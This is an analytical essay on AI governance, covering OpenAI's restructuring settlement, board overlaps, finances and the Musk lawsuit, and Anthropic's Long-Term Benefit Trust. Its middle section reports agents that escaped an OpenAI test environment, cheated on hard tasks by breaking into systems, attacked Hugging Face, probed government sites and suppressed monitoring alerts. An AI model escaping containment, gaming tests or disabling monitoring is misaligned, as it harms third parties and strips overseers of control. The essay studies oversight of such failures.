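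Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion worth from it. If the 2023 crisis were repeated, OpenAI would find it easier to buy computing elsewhere, but Microsoft could still offer departing researchers a place to continue much of the same work.

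The most unusual term requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide "safety and security issues". The usual PBC rule, under which directors balance interests, would have allowed them to put safety first but would not have required it.

The rule depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon clearly counts. But if the company moved engineers from monitoring its models to a new product, management could call that an ordinary budget decision, and the directors would go back to balancing competing interests. In a review of the settlement's first year, Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had never publicly explained how it makes this distinction.

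The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee received the strongest power, which is to require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. A contract that OpenAI has not published is supposed to give the committee a right of approval over safety matters at the company. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the memorandum mentions only releases when it describes what the committee may halt, so it is less certain that the committee could stop a training run or the company's internal use of a model. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for two delays and met no resistance.

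The attorneys general secured advance notice of major changes and regular information about the company. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. California may hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. California is also entitled to advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Senior company officials must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year.

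These terms require OpenAI to notify the attorneys general but don't give them a veto. An attorney general who opposed a proposed change would have to persuade OpenAI or sue. The memorandum also contains no specific duty to report a dangerous test result or a safety incident. The closest term requires OpenAI to provide "timely information about its operations" for the regular meetings. The attorneys general were supervising a charity, and the settlement addresses a charity supervisor's concerns, whereas an AI regulator would give news of a dangerous model much higher priority than notice of a new class of shares.

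The attorneys general were also bargaining for their states. The first commitment in the California memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta lists the company's promise to stay in California alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority for safety. A state that has just celebrated keeping a large employer may hesitate to sue it.

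CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics saw many gaps in the settlement. Even so, two state attorneys general with no AI statute obtained a binding safety rule from one of the world's leading AI companies. They could do this only because a charity controlled the company and wanted their consent to the restructuring.

### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but most of the people who would have to vote for a dismissal are themselves company directors. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Kolter, attends that board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Every other member of the Safety and Security Committee was therefore also a director of the company the committee oversaw.

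In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. On 9 September the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board but not the company's. This left two of the Foundation's eleven directors without a seat on the company's board.

OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before a deadline set by the California memorandum, which called for at least one "current" Foundation director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Read literally, that meant an existing director had to leave the company's board. OpenAI added a new director instead, so everyone who sat on both boards stayed on both. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the settlement, still counts the requirement as met but calls it the bare minimum. Replacing the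 company's board would take six of the Foundation board's eleven votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four colleagues who sit on the company's board themselves.

OpenAI says its boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, because a separate Foundation board would see less of the business and depend more on what managers chose to tell it. The directors who dismissed Altman lost partly because they had little support inside the company, and directors who know its executives and plans might handle a similar dispute better.

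But familiarity makes it harder to judge a decision afterwards. If the company's board approves a risky plan, nine of its members could object as Foundation directors only by deciding that they had been wrong. Their legal duties on the two boards also differ on matters other than safety, because only the company's directors must weigh stockholders' returns. The settlement's remedy is yearly training by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

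The Foundation also seems to have few people of its own to check the company's work. The company must give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree, so the Foundation could demand a team of safety engineers. Not For Private Gain found no public sign by September 2026 that the Foundation had any oversight staff, although it had hired several people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

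### A charity with one investment

Even independent directors who own no OpenAI shares have a financial reason to protect the share price, because the Foundation's wealth depends on it.

In its first tax filing since the restructuring, the Foundation reported holdings of about $167 billion on 31 December 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks this down into $140.2 billion of shares in the company and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The New York Times called the Foundation the country's largest charity by estimated assets, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

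Suppose the Safety and Security Committee holds back a major model and OpenAI's valuation falls by 10 per cent as a result. The Foundation loses about $16.7 billion:

$$0.10 \times \$167\text{ billion} = \$16.7\text{ billion}$$

That is roughly 400 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. The true loss could be somewhat larger, because a right to receive shares if their price rises above a certain level usually loses value faster than the shares do.

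The holdings have probably grown since that filing. Not For Private Gain valued them at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and at that value the same fall would cost about $20 billion. The last percentage OpenAI published is the 26 per cent from the closing. Any new shares sold to investors since then would have diluted that stake.

Directors would have good reason to worry about such a loss, since charity law expects them to protect the charity's assets. The money could pay for research into diseases, and a director could sincerely believe that losing $16.7 billion for medicine would do more harm than a small risk from a new model. The safety rule stops the company's directors from weighing the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation. But the mission is to benefit humanity, and the Foundation's grants are supposed to do that too, so the directors can still consider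 the value of the shares as part of the mission.

The conflict would be sharpest if OpenAI had to honour its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The directors would have to support a decision that might destroy most of the Foundation's endowment. A public listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, would add to the pressure, because everyone could see the share price fall within minutes of a delay.

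A regulator's budget does not shrink when it blocks a product. Agencies have other reasons to go easy on an industry, such as California's concern about jobs, but few public officials have had to choose between stopping a company and keeping their institution's wealth.

### The directors' other interests

Some directors also have their own money in companies that do business with OpenAI. Much of the evidence comes from documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which the *OpenAI Report Card* summarises from a critic's point of view. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. In total, his interests in companies that do business with OpenAI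 are worth more than $2 billion. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Vélez and Vince, the two bankers who joined in July, both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The settlement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, with no relationship "that could compromise their judgment". The company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily meets the requirement if "independent" is read narrowly to mean not employed by the company. Not For Private Gain argues that most directors have business ties that could affect their judgement when the mission and the company's finances conflict.

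These ties vary in seriousness. A bank that uses ChatGPT would hardly suffer if OpenAI delayed its next model by two months, and its chief executive might want a safer product. A shareholder in a chip supplier gains whenever OpenAI builds faster. A conflict over one contract is fairly easy to handle, because the director can leave the room for the vote. Excusing a director from every decision that affects how fast the company grows is harder, and those decisions include most of the important ones about safety.

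The House Oversight Committee also opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to disclose much more about such dealings. The disclosures would primarily help investors, although the public could read them too.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to have a court decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, after the other founders refused him control. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft for helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled.

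The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had turned the nonprofit into a "shell" by moving its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had come with no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce, and that he had favoured a for-profit arm. They also pointed out that he had founded a competitor, xAI, before he sued.

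On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury thought he had known about the conduct for longer than that. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

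Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit the next day and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", The Decoder (2026) reported. His chances look poor. The judge said substantial evidence supported the jury and, according to Fortune (2026), suggested an appeal would be difficult. The law professor Shubha Ghosh, in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, says findings on time limits can be appealed only in very rare circumstances, because such limits are usually clear rules.

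OpenAI therefore won without a ruling that it had been faithful to its mission. The attorneys general had already settled, so their review produced no judgment on that question either. Musk's case also fits the concern in *Holt* that few people will pay to sue on a charity's behalf unless they gain from it, since his competing company stood to benefit if he won. The trial still benefited the public by putting directors under oath and revealing their business interests.

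### Is a rich nonprofit in control better than a poor one?

OpenAI replies that the mission needs both money and control, and that the Foundation now has both. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor argues that the restructuring gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and that its stake grows as the company succeeds. OpenAI also argues that a simpler structure helps it raise capital and keep talented staff. If OpenAI is right that leading AI companies need enormous sums, a board that refused to restructure might have kept full control of a company that no longer had much influence over AI.

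The old structure had promised the charity a fortune only in an extreme case. Let *V* be all the profit OpenAI ever distributes and *C* the total that the caps would have let investors and employees take. The old nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. A 26 per cent stake brings in 0.26*V*, leaving aside the warrant and any dilution. The two are equal when

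$$V - C = 0.26V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{C}{0.74} \approx 1.35C$$

The charity does better under the new arrangement below that point and under the old one above it. With a hypothetical cap of $1 trillion, if OpenAI distributed $1 trillion, the old nonprofit would get nothing and the Foundation would get $260 billion. If OpenAI distributed $3 trillion, the old nonprofit would get $2 trillion and the Foundation $780 billion. The warrant narrows this gap.

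The Foundation gave up a claim on the profits from extreme success in exchange for a share of the profits from ordinary success. That trade would be wise for a normal charity, but OpenAI's founders had adopted the profit cap with extreme success in mind. Altman said in 2020 that if OpenAI captured an almost unlimited amount of value, it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have it.

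Critics doubt that the Foundation is independent enough for its wealth to matter. One asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics during the litigation did little to reassure other charities. Most of the Foundation's wealth exists only on paper, and in March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1 per cent of its holdings. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent a year, but the Foundation is a public charity, so the rule does not apply to it. It also made its first full-time hires only that March, so slow spending in its first year is weak evidence of bad faith.

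The grants may do a great deal of good, but they are separate from oversight. A charity can fund excellent medical research without ever questioning a release. The $167 billion is useful to a public-interest board that is supposed to restrain an AI company mainly if some of it pays for people who can test the company's models and tell the directors when to say no.

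## OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face: the board's committee and the state compared

In July 2026, within nine months of its settlement with the attorneys general, OpenAI lost control of some of its models. A large group of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task with little human direction, left an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee was already in place when it began. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated afterwards and sued both the Foundation and OpenAI.

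### The attack and the missed warnings

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its products so that it could see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on very hard test problems looked for the answers elsewhere, and many of them cooperated although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to Hugging Face, the intruders had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI said the attack had not affected its own customers' data, but called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

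OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and made repairs. It resumed testing two days later, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, in which the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

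The committee can overrule only the decisions it hears about, and it probably did not know what the agents had been doing. OpenAI says that even the leaders handling the July security incident did not understand this. Reporting broke down near the bottom of the company, when the people on call let the test continue.

The table sets the two responses side by side.

| 2026 | OpenAI and the Foundation | Public authorities |
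|---|---|---|
| Late May to 7 July | Staff notice early signs, investigate and resume testing | No known action |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | No known action |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI detects the agents, stops the tests and discloses its role; it says it is briefing the committee | No known action |
| August | OpenAI delays its Astra model, announces a two-week pause in some training and publishes its investigation | The White House learns of the delay from OpenAI |
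| September | OpenAI releases Astra; Paul Christiano joins the committee; agents escape again; OpenAI pauses training a second time | California announces an investigation and serves a subpoena on the 30th |
| October | Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents | California's investigation continues |
| November | OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out | California sues on the 16th |

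OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert that exposed the agents. California took 71 days from OpenAI's public disclosure to serve a subpoena and 118 days to sue. No outside authority could have matched the company's speed, because only the company could see its computers and switch off the tests. But OpenAI's engineers were the ones who acted, so their speed is evidence of what a company can do in an emergency with or without a public-interest board.

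### What the committee did

In its first account of the attack, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the board's committee on new security controls and their effect on research. It said the committee was overseeing the investigation, and promised to take the finished review to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders that advises management.

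OpenAI's later publications contain less about the committee. Its technical report of 26 August says that the investigation and repairs went through the company's "established safety governance processes", then describes the committee's role in general terms. The report also says that during the emergency response, the teams reported to executive leadership. The committee does not appear in OpenAI's shorter article of the same day, its 18 August announcement of the training pause, or its 1 September explanation of why Astra was safe to release.

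None of these publications gives the date the committee first heard of the attack or of the warnings that preceded it. They do not record whether the committee asked for the pause, approved the restart, attached conditions to Astra or disagreed with management. They also include no finding by the committee itself.

CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported on 10 September that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. It also described the committee as having the final say on new releases, including Astra the week before. If that is correct, the committee at least allowed Astra's release, and it has not published its reasons.

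Despite its public silence, the committee may have questioned executives closely and insisted on the pause. Directors who expect lawsuits have good reason to say little, and executives may speak more frankly to directors who keep what they hear confidential. But the public then cannot tell whether the committee challenged executives or just listened to briefings and agreed.

Christiano (2026), who joined both the committee and the Foundation's board, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does not yet meet that standard. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment is the clearest change the Foundation made to its oversight after the attack. The Foundation chose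 a critic with relevant expertise, although it also had to meet the settlement's deadline for a more separate board.

The attack also exposed a gap in the committee's formal powers. The most explicit of these is to halt a release, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release decision would have brought it before the committee. Even if the committee could have ordered the tests to stop, it would first have needed to know they were dangerous. A board that concentrates on launches can miss the period when a model is most capable and has the fewest safeguards.

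OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the attack. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, checked OpenAI's understanding of what the agents had done. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, investigated why the models had behaved as they did and published a separate report. Their involvement makes OpenAI's technical account more credible. However, the outside investigators examined the models' behaviour, and OpenAI reviewed its own handling of the early warnings itself. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can let a company keep some of an expert's work confidential.

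After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's board hired its own law firm to investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's accounts of the 2026 attack name no investigator working for the committee. Such an investigator could have asked who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, what the committee had asked about internal testing before then, and whether managers had told the committee enough.

### Two pauses in training

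The strongest evidence for private oversight is that OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work without being ordered to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to many more of its tests and training runs, which took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

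OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Under that policy, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at this level until it had better safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent.

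The episode therefore counts in favour of written safety policies. OpenAI had set itself a limit before it knew which model would reach it, and when one did, it accepted a delay that cost money. A government without a suitable law might have needed months to force the same delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official described OpenAI's notice of the delay as voluntary. If OpenAI had said nothing, the administration might not have known there was a decision to examine.

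OpenAI itself decided when the danger had passed. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced four days later that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had meaningful evidence for this. In one test, modelled on the July attack, it gave its models very hard problems and a tempting chance to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and judged the result, and it was losing time and revenue for as long as Astra stayed unreleased.

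Agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment again on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made after the July attack had proved insufficient. In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models for a second time. Hours earlier, it had disclosed a review of several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

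Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the company in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. He said that the known cases of agents breaking out belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, involved the same few models, and resulted from test procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. The company had begun monitoring every training run and had moved between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing away from training. This reasonably explains the attack on Hugging Face and the other summer incidents, but not the September escape, which happened after OpenAI had changed its procedures.

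OpenAI's disclosures were uneven. It told the public about its role in the July attack within about a day of discovering it, but the Australian government said that OpenAI had taken 84 days to notify it of a breach of the country's national health-care system. In early October Altman said that more incidents would become public but that none was as severe as those already known (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). An independent committee could have set a deadline for telling victims and published the company's record of meeting it. OpenAI has not announced any such deadline set by its committee.

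### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced his investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. By suing the Foundation too, Bonta treated the nonprofit as jointly answerable for the company's conduct, although its formal role is oversight.

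Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He says about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He also says the company broke its own internal policies, put growth and speed ahead of safety, and deceived customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

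OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for detecting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

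His reply answers the charge of indifference better than the charge of deception. Publishing a long report after an attack shows some willingness to be open, but Bonta's case depends largely on what OpenAI had promised beforehand and what its staff already knew. OpenAI's conduct may look less unusual because other laboratories face the same problem, but that doesn't make its assurances true.

According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 such incidents public. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was still searching its records back to January and many of the undisclosed cases may have been minor, as Altman's remark in October suggests. The two totals could also use different definitions of losing control. Outsiders cannot check these explanations because there is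 no public list of the incidents.

It is unclear whether the committee knew of the 80 incidents. If it did, it accepted that the public would hear of about a third of them. If it did not, a state official with a subpoena learned something basic about OpenAI's safety that the committee responsible for overseeing it had not. Accepting partial disclosure would be defensible if the other incidents were harmless, but the committee has not explained itself.

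California also had difficulty getting information. Bonta says that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The 2025 settlement had already entitled his office to quarterly meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations. OpenAI apparently had not disclosed the figure of 80 in those meetings, since he describes it as a recent admission.

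Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so they could have demanded the full list of incidents at any time since July. The attorney general has less access, because a company treats a prosecutor as an opponent and its lawyers have good reason to disclose as little as the law allows. A subpoena is slower and OpenAI can contest it, but a judge can enforce it if the company refuses to comply. The attorney general also had a stronger reason than the directors to make the facts public.

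Delaware's attorney general has also issued a subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, has demanded information from OpenAI. Delaware's office supervises the Foundation as a charity, so it could ask whether the directors properly oversaw the company. The Commission can act nationwide, but its main tool in such cases is a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Federal political leaders showed little interest in going further. President Trump agreed with China's president in September to share information on AI dangers, but Condon reports that Trump also told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

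Two general laws support California's case. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and lets a court order the person responsible to remove the danger. Neither sets a standard for how securely a company must test an AI model, so Bonta must persuade a judge that OpenAI's promises were misleading, or that its testing was unfair or threatened the public. A specialised regulator could instead have shown that the company had broken a rule about containment.

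California also acted only after the harm. No state official had inspected the test environment in June, and OpenAI did not need state approval to resume testing in July. The nuisance claim, however, concerns a danger that Bonta says still exists. He supports it with later evidence, including OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also quotes a sentence warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which he attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same sentence appears in the statement Christiano published on joining the Foundation's board.

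### A $400,000 penalty and a court order

Bonta asks for $2,500 for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, and held both the Foundation and the company responsible for all of them, the penalty would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

The Foundation's reported holdings at the end of 2025 were more than 400,000 times this total. A sum that small would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to delay a training run. If the Foundation persuaded the court that it had taken no part in the violations, the total would fall to $200,000.

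The real count could be very different, because the law sets a price for each violation and leaves the court to decide what one violation is. Losing control of an agent is not automatically an unfair business practice, so some of the 80 incidents might not count at all. On the other hand, a judge might count each of the 700 agents said to have joined the July attack, which would give $3.5 million for two defendants. The charge of deception could produce a far larger figure if the court counted the people whom OpenAI misled. With one million misled customers, a purely hypothetical number, the penalty would be

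$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$5\text{ billion}$$

Bonta would have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and the defendants would argue that a penalty of that size bore no relation to the harm. Because the penalty could range from $200,000 to billions of dollars, the law doesn't help a company much in deciding how much to spend on safety, though the uncertainty does give OpenAI a reason to settle.

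Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits may be hard to calculate because the main model in the attack was never for sale. The state would have to show how reckless testing contributed to profits from other products, perhaps by bringing them to market sooner.

A court order could matter more than any of these payments. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests, monitor them continuously, report every escape within a fixed time and let an outside expert check its compliance. OpenAI has already adopted some of these measures voluntarily and can relax them when they become too expensive. Under a court order, it would need the judge's permission to do so, and the judge could punish disobedience as contempt of court. The order could also cover models that OpenAI only tests or uses internally.

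A judge writing such an order would have no staff of AI engineers, and a safeguard that looks adequate at trial may be obsolete by the time an appeal ends. Vague terms would lead to arguments over what OpenAI had to do, but very detailed ones might require it to keep using a bad method. If the case settles, OpenAI and Bonta's office could write the terms themselves and revise them more easily, though the public might learn less about what happened.

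The lawsuit could also reveal what the committee did, as Elon Musk's lawsuit revealed how the 2023 board worked. To defend itself, the Foundation may want to show that its directors asked hard questions and insisted on changes, and Bonta's lawyers can ask for the minutes and briefings that would show whether they did. If the committee performed well in July, the state's lawsuit may finally let the public know.

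Any court order will bind only OpenAI and the Foundation. Pusateri's complaint that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem is a weak defence for OpenAI, but it points to a real limit of the remedy. Other laboratories test models with similar abilities, and a judgment against OpenAI would serve as a warning to them but would not set out exactly what they must do. Pusateri said OpenAI wanted safety standards "for the entire industry", which neither its board nor a single lawsuit can set.

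## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which has a written power to halt a release, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to act through other people to stop a dangerous model. The Trust has no say in day-to-day management. It chooses directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive and his staff decide what to release. Since Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its founders and employees have been able to obstruct part of this process.

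### One share and four directors

The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, this share generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board, four of the seven directors, but carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors partly in shares. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this pushes directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. Becoming a public benefit corporation had not changed that, so Anthropic wanted the Trust to be "a different kind of stockholder", one whose support a majority of directors would need to keep their seats.

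Anthropic did not expect the trustees to get involved in ordinary business, because it thought safety and commercial success usually went together. Revenue paid for the advanced models its safety researchers worked on. The Trust was meant for extreme events, when trustees could, for example, make sure that executives had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect them from theft by foreign states, before trying to be first to market.

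Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors cannot pack the Trust with friendly members. The arrangement depends heavily on the people involved at the start. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calling it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier said the founders' role in picking the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

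The trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's 2023 announcement gives no figure for their pay, if they receive any. The Trust itself has no financial stake in the share price either. This is an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, which could lose billions of dollars if its own committee delayed a model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a charitable Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price of $83. But the fund is separate from the Trust, so trustees who forced a delay would not reduce their own institution's endowment.

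The trustees can ask the company for information, which it can sometimes refuse to give, and they are entitled to advance notice of certain major actions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood in early October: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Selling customers access to a new model transfers neither the model nor any shares, so the trustees might learn of a planned launch only if somebody told them or they asked.

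### Three years to reach a majority

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. When it announced the final design in 2023, it promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, as the company passed time and fundraising milestones. Anthropic chose a gradual transfer because it wanted room to correct mistakes in an experimental structure and thought a young company worked best with few people to consult.

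In 2024 Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, became the first director the Trust chose for Anthropic's board. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in 2025. On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority of the board.

That was well inside the four-year limit. But when the business ethicist Ewan Kingston reviewed whether the Trust had really elected a majority as promised, he answered "Kinda". The count includes Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not mention the Trust, and loops could identify him as the Trust's choice only by elimination.

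The majority was also short-lived. Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the Trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one. Its search may have been slow for good reason, since few people understand the business, have no stake in a competitor and want the job. Even so, the Trust's main power is to fill board seats, and it left one open while Anthropic prepared for one of the largest listings in history.

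Turnover among the trustees has also been high. Of the original five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust, remains. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. When Anthropic's shares began trading, one of the five seats was empty, and the other trustees besides Shah were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, had reported Stubbs's appointment four weeks earlier.

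The four are eminent, and Bernanke has more experience than almost anyone of making unpopular decisions that move markets. Unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety, and two had been in the post for less than six months when the company listed. So they would depend more on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them whether a test result was alarming.

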